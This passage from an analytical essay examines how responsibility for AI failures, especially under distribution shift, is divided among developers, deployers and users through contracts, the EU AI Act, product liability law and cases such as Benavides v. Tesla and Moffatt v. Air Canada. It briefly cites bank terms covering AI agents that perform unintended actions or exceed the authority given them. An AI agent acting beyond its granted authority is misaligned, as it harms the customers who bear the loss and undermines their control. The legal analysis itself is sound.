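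### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish calls this a **moral crumple zone** because the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

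One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A blocked filter led to a shutdown, and a relief valve that should have closed again stuck open, so cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

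Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but objects to blaming only them when designers had chosen the instruments and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the same filters.

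*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) finds the same structure in the documentation of software projects that use AI agents. Cooper and colleagues see it in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, where blaming the driver for misuse can hide the role of an unclear or misleading description of what the system does. Some evidence suggests that the public assigns responsibility more fairly than headline writers do. *The Accountability Horizon* cites work by Noh in which ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved.

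A weakness of Elish's definition is that it sets no threshold for how little control an operator must have. Nearly every operator has some, so a careless nurse could claim to be a crumple zone. For the hospital alarm, comparing nurses' response rates in the log is a reasonable test. If most nurses leave about 40% of alarms unanswered, replacing one of them would change nothing, and the fault is in the system. If one nurse ignores 90% while colleagues with the same patients ignore 10%, there is a case against that nurse.

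A manual that says the clinician makes the final decision makes nurses responsible for that decision without giving them any of the information they would need to recognise a wrong score.

### Uses nobody foresaw and models nobody can inspect

Developers object that they cannot foresee every use of what they sell. The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Hilbert cites an estimate that GPT-4 could receive about $10^{640{,}000}$ different full-length prompts, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these. Deployers reply that they cannot inspect a proprietary model. According to Cooper and colleagues, suppliers refuse independent audits because, they say, audits would expose trade secrets.

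A developer can't foresee every use of its model, but it can say who was in the training data. A hospital can measure a sepsis alarm's error on 1,000 of its own patients, even if it can't see inside the model. But it can't test the alarm on groups it rarely sees. If six of its septic patients each year are pregnant, it would need many years to learn how well the alarm works for them. A developer with 100 such hospitals as customers could collect 600 cases in one year. Testing on rare groups should therefore be the developer's job, with records that the hospitals supply.

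Hilbert argues that to be responsible for a harm, a developer need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact output. The maker of a fair die can't know which number will come up, but can calculate how often the same number will come up five times in a row. If such a run would do damage, a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person who rolls the die.

A warning should shift responsibility from the developer to the deployer only if the deployer can act on it. If any warning were enough, developers would have a reason to warn about everything. A hospital can't act on "the model may make mistakes", which is true of every model. If the developer warns that the model misses half of septic patients over 80, the hospital can keep using its old checks for those patients.

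Victims face a further problem because someone else usually holds the evidence. Hilbert proposes presuming that a system is defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Cooper and colleagues go further, favouring strict liability for many such harms, under which the party best placed to prevent the harm pays even if nobody proves it was at fault. They argue that this encourages extraordinary care and stops victims from bearing losses caused by bad luck.

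The company was best placed to prevent the harm that came from the training population, and the hospital was best placed to prevent the harm that came from the threshold. Making the company strictly liable for both would be simpler for patients, but the hospital would then have less reason to read its own alarm log. It would be better to let the patient claim from either, and then presume against whichever of them can't produce its records, the company for the training data or the hospital for the log. Europe has yet to settle such questions. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for rules on AI liability after an earlier proposal was withdrawn.

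### How contracts shift losses

A contract often determines who bears a loss before anyone asks who was at fault. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the model's output and for judging whether it is accurate and appropriate for the customer's purpose. A firm that builds a hospital chatbot on an OpenAI model must therefore find out whether it works in hospitals. This is partly fair, since the firm knows the hospital and OpenAI does not, but the firm has probably never seen the training data of the model it must evaluate.

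OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, shift one kind of loss from the deployer to the developer. With some exceptions, OpenAI will cover customers who use its models through their own software if someone claims that the output infringes intellectual property. A patient's claim that the chatbot gave dangerous advice would not be an intellectual property claim.

The *Terms of use* of JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, apply to anyone who uses an AI agent on its systems or causes someone else to deploy one. That person is responsible for errors that result when the agent misinterprets instructions, even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must also identify itself as an AI agent, and the bank may block it at any time. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in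 October 2026 that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them.

Suppose an agent does get in and pays $4,000 when the customer told it to pay a $400 bill. Under these terms the customer is responsible, though the limits on liability do not reduce the bank's legal obligations to its clients. The bank has a good argument for holding the customer responsible, because it neither built the agent nor chose to use it. But the developer, unlike the customer, knew how the agent was trained and had a good way to test it. The developer also gained from the customer's use of the agent.

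For the reasons given earlier, much of the loss should pass from the customer to the developer. Whether it does depends on a separate contract between them. If that contract also makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, the customer pays for the whole loss despite being the least able to prevent the error.

A contract has less effect on people who never signed it, such as a patient who has no agreement with the company that built the hospital's alarm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a European directive that member states must adopt by 9 December 2026 prevents sellers from using a contract clause against an injured person, but it does not cover purely financial losses such as a mistaken payment.

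The company and the hospital can still agree on how to divide the cost. A sensible contract for the sepsis alarm would have the company repay losses caused by undisclosed gaps in the training data, and have the hospital bear losses caused by its own choice of threshold. It would also require both to keep records that show which of these caused a loss.

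## What the law requires and how courts have assigned blame

A software company and a hospital can agree on who pays when an alarm fails, but legislation determines what each must do beforehand and whom a patient can sue. In the European Union, the two most important laws are the AI Act, which regulators enforce with fines, and a new directive on defective products, which lets injured people claim compensation. Both have rules for products used in conditions their makers did not prepare for, though neither uses the term "distribution shift".

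### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A sepsis alarm will usually be high-risk too, because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

The European Commission's *Article 10* contains the rule closest to the problem of shift. It requires a provider's training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. $P$ must therefore resemble $Q$ as the provider has described it.

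Whether the data is acceptable therefore depends heavily on that description. If the alarm company in the earlier example says its product is for adults in general hospitals, data with hardly anyone over 80 would probably break the rule. If the company says the product is for adults under 80, the same data would be acceptable, and the hospital would know not to rely on the alarm for older patients.

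However narrowly a provider describes its system's purpose, the European Commission's *Article 9* also requires it to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour. If hospitals tend to switch on adult alarms in children's wards, the provider has to consider what would happen there. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

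The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. *Article 13* requires instructions that state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups. Half of the septic patients in the example were over 80, so the company would find it hard to argue that results for that group were unnecessary.

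Critics say these duties are too vague. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the Act does not properly define "sufficiently representative". This is a serious problem because no two hospitals have the same patients, and a provider needs to know how much difference is allowed. The handbook also objects that the definition of foreseeable misuse does not make clear whose intention counts. This objection is weaker because the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use intended by the provider.

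*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, but also identifies legal shortcomings in them. One gap concerns models that change their own environment. Article 15's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale, so it does not cover a lender's fixed model that leads applicants to buy different shoes. Article 10 covers part of the gap by requiring providers to look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

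### What deployers must do, and monitoring after sale

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who has no time to examine patients, or no permission to disagree with the software, does not meet that requirement. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the alarm is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

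Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the alarm on its own patients before switching it on. A silent trial, which would have exposed the poor results for patients over 80, is voluntary unless the provider's instructions call for one. The hospital must keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months of logs can reveal a large drop in performance on a common condition, but a hospital that sees six pregnant patients with sepsis a year would have records of only about three.

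The provider can combine records from many hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply. The Commission must publish guidance on this, with a template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

The amended Act also makes it easier to check results by group. Until July 2026, it allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to deployers when the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the change does not require anyone to look for bias.

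### The new dates and the systems they leave out

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
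| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley reads the exemption as covering a whole product model, so a company could keep selling new copies of an old alarm after 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. These may include the alarms in many public hospitals.

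This exemption is poorly suited to the problem of shift. A significant change to the software ends it, but a change in the patients does not, even if that change reduces the alarm's accuracy far more. Suppose a private hospital buys an exempt alarm in 2029 and opens a geriatric ward a year later. The Act's high-risk duties would still not apply to the alarm, although the hospital would remain subject to medical-device law and its ordinary duty of care.

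### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties, even if it sells nothing, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the intended purpose. Local retraining can meet this definition. Epic, for example, designed the second version of its sepsis model for hospitals to tune on their own records. If a provider includes such tuning in its assessment, a hospital that follows the plan should remain a deployer. If the hospital's data scientists retrain the model on their own initiative, the hospital may become the provider of the retrained model and have to meet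 the rules on data, testing and documentation itself. A hospital could therefore face its largest legal burden for retraining locally, which is often the best remedy for shift.

A hospital that used an adult alarm on a children's ward would break its duty to follow the instructions. But it would not clearly become a provider, because nobody would have changed the software.

Changing the purpose of a general assistant is easier. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company does so anyway. The company may then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer quoted in the article calls this a "massive time bomb".

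Under the July amendments, the original provider will have to tell a new provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. This duty starts with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest, after which a breach can lead to a fine. But the duty will not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, the employer would then have all the duties but no right to Microsoft's help. This seems fair, because "do not use this to screen applicants" is a warning an employer can follow. It would be less fair if developers forbade every high-risk use in their terms while their sales staff encouraged such uses.

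### Planned updates to American medical devices

American law deals with retraining through a **predetermined change control plan**, which Congress added to the medical-device statute in December 2022. Normally, a device maker needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. With such a plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA approves the plan, can make them without applying again.

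In its guidance, the FDA asks for three documents. The first lists the planned changes, the second explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and the third weighs the benefits and risks. For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on records from new hospitals. The maker could release the new version only if it caught at least 80% of cases in a fresh test, and at least 75% in every age group.

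The maker has to choose the test and the pass mark before it sees the results. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so it could not turn an alarm for adults into one for children. But the plan governs only changes that the maker decides to make, so it may never apply if the patients change and the maker does nothing. The FDA acknowledged this gap in September 2025, when it asked the public how to detect and measure declines in AI devices' performance after release.

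### Responsibility inside an AI company

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must manage "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. They can show how they do so by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part that deals with responsibility inside the company. A signatory has to assign four tasks:

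| Task | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages its risks, typically from the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks day to day |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the managers who own the risks and checking their work |
| Assurance | Giving the board an independent opinion on whether the process works |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Banks have a similar arrangement, in which traders do not audit their own trades. It could help with distribution shift, because a manager who wants to release a model has a motive to believe its test results will hold up in use, and someone with a different job has to check whether they will. But the code divides responsibility only within the developer. It does not cover the hospital that builds a chatbot on the model or decide who compensates a patient.

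### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for harm from defective products and replaces a law from 1985. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

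Several countries will be late in passing the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so for a time patients' rights will depend on where they live.

The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new law includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

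A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

Not every case a sepsis alarm misses should count as a defect. A hospital that buys an alarm advertised to catch 80% of cases can't expect it to catch them all. But the alarm in the example caught only 50% of cases in patients over 80, and its instructions didn't warn of this. A court could reasonably call that a defect.

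Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under their control. A company that can update its alarm may therefore be liable if a change in patients makes the alarm unsafe and the company sends no update. The directive's wording seems to allow liability for a decline in performance caused only by new patients, but the courts will have to decide.

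Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer too. A hospital that retrains an alarm without the manufacturer's involvement could therefore become the provider under one law and the manufacturer under the other.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be hard for the family of the 84-year-old who died without an alarm, because the company holds the test results. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's data rules could therefore help a patient in court, but only once those rules apply, which has been delayed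 to 2028.

Causation is harder to prove. If the alarm had worked as advertised, it would have had about a 60% chance of sounding for this patient. Nurses answered only 60% of alarms promptly, so the chance that someone would have come in time was about 36%. A court that requires proof that the alarm's failure more likely than not caused the harm would reject the claim on that figure alone.

The directive helps claimants because courts presume the link if the harm is typical of the defect. Courts can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* stresses that companies can rebut these presumptions, and the alarm company would surely try to use the 36% to do so. With the hospital's records, the company could avoid paying, so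 the family has good reason to sue the hospital as well.

**Defences.** A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A company cannot use this defence merely because it failed to read the literature, and member states may limit it. The defence should fail here because researchers have written about dataset shift for decades, and the alarm company could have found the defect simply by counting the alarm's misses by age. It might succeed if a new disease made the alarm useless before anyone could have noticed.

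The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects can't claim under it. It also doesn't make a hospital liable as a manufacturer merely for setting a bad threshold. Victims need another law for such claims.

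### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered some of these claims. It would have kept fault as the basis of a claim but made the claim easier to prove. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, it could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused the output, or the lack of output, that led to the harm. These rules might have helped a patient sue a hospital that had ignored its alarm log for a year. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

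The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

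The centre-right opposes new rules. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the July amendments, said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Companies still preparing for one set of duties can fairly ask for time before they get another.

The new product directive weakens the charger comparison, because it will treat software much like a charger. But the AI Act does not fill the remaining gap, because it mainly imposes duties and fines and gives an injured patient no right to compensation. The case for a new law is strongest for claims against deployers and for losses the product directive does not cover, such as a missed job. It is less clear whether the 2022 proposal would have been enough, since a claimant would still have had to prove fault or meet the conditions for presuming it.

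### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have begun to divide blame between the makers and users of automated systems. One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

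In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million (Tesla's share was about $42.6 million) and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The case partly concerned a shift in where Autopilot was used. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering function was meant for limited-access highways, which have no junctions of this kind, but the car's software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked this and that its marketing had made drivers too trusting. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator, and said that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

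A jury does not give reasons, so the 33% can't be divided among the choice of road, the marketing and the weak checks on drivers' attention. An inattentive driver could also have caused a similar crash on a highway. But Tesla could find out where each car was, which gave it more control over the deployment environment than the maker of a hospital alarm usually has.

How much victims can collect from a manufacturer also depends on the jurisdiction. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Under the new European directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from the maker of a defective car. Evidence was also a problem. Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash, but a specialist hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's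 computer.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to divide responsibility between driver and company before a crash happens. The government will authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Every authorised vehicle must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

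The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. They lose this protection if the car asks them to take over, with enough warning, and they don't. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Company managers can be prosecuted if they hide or falsify safety information.

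Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims don't have to find out whether the software, a sensor or a missing update caused the crash. The insurer may refuse or limit payment to an owner who altered the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

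An authorisation under the Act specifies the locations and circumstances in which the car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather, so a company has to say what $Q$ is and show that the car is safe there. These rules would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot required constant supervision and would not have qualified as self-driving. The Act also restricts marketing such systems as self-driving, which addresses another of the complaints against Tesla. The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

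### Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday

Some well-known cases about AI have little to do with distribution shift. In November 2022, for example, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

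In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound.

An airline should expect customers to ask its chatbot about bereavement fares, so nothing suggests that the deployment environment was unusual. The chatbot's answer was wrong, and Air Canada could have found the mistake by testing it with the same question.

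*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

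In July 2024, a federal judge in California let much of the case continue. She ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Even if Mobley is right, shift may not be the cause. A model trained on employers' past choices can predict those choices accurately, both in training and in use, while reproducing the employers' prejudices. The problem would then be the label, as it was for the algorithm that predicted medical costs. Shift could contribute if the developer fitted the model to one employer's applicants and sold it to another employer whose applicants had a different mix of ages. To tell the two causes apart, the court would need to know what the model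 learned to predict and how its recommendations differed between employers.

The agency ruling matters for failures of either kind because, without it, a developer could say the employer made the decision, and the employer could say it only followed the software.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would fail in California for this reason alone.

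A company can still argue in its defence that its system did not cause the harm, that someone else shares the fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Foreseeability is the most relevant of these to distribution shift. A developer whose alarm fails on older patients can't blame the alarm, but it can claim that it could not have foreseen the failure. The patient's lawyer will then ask how many people over 80 were in the training data and whether the company had checked.
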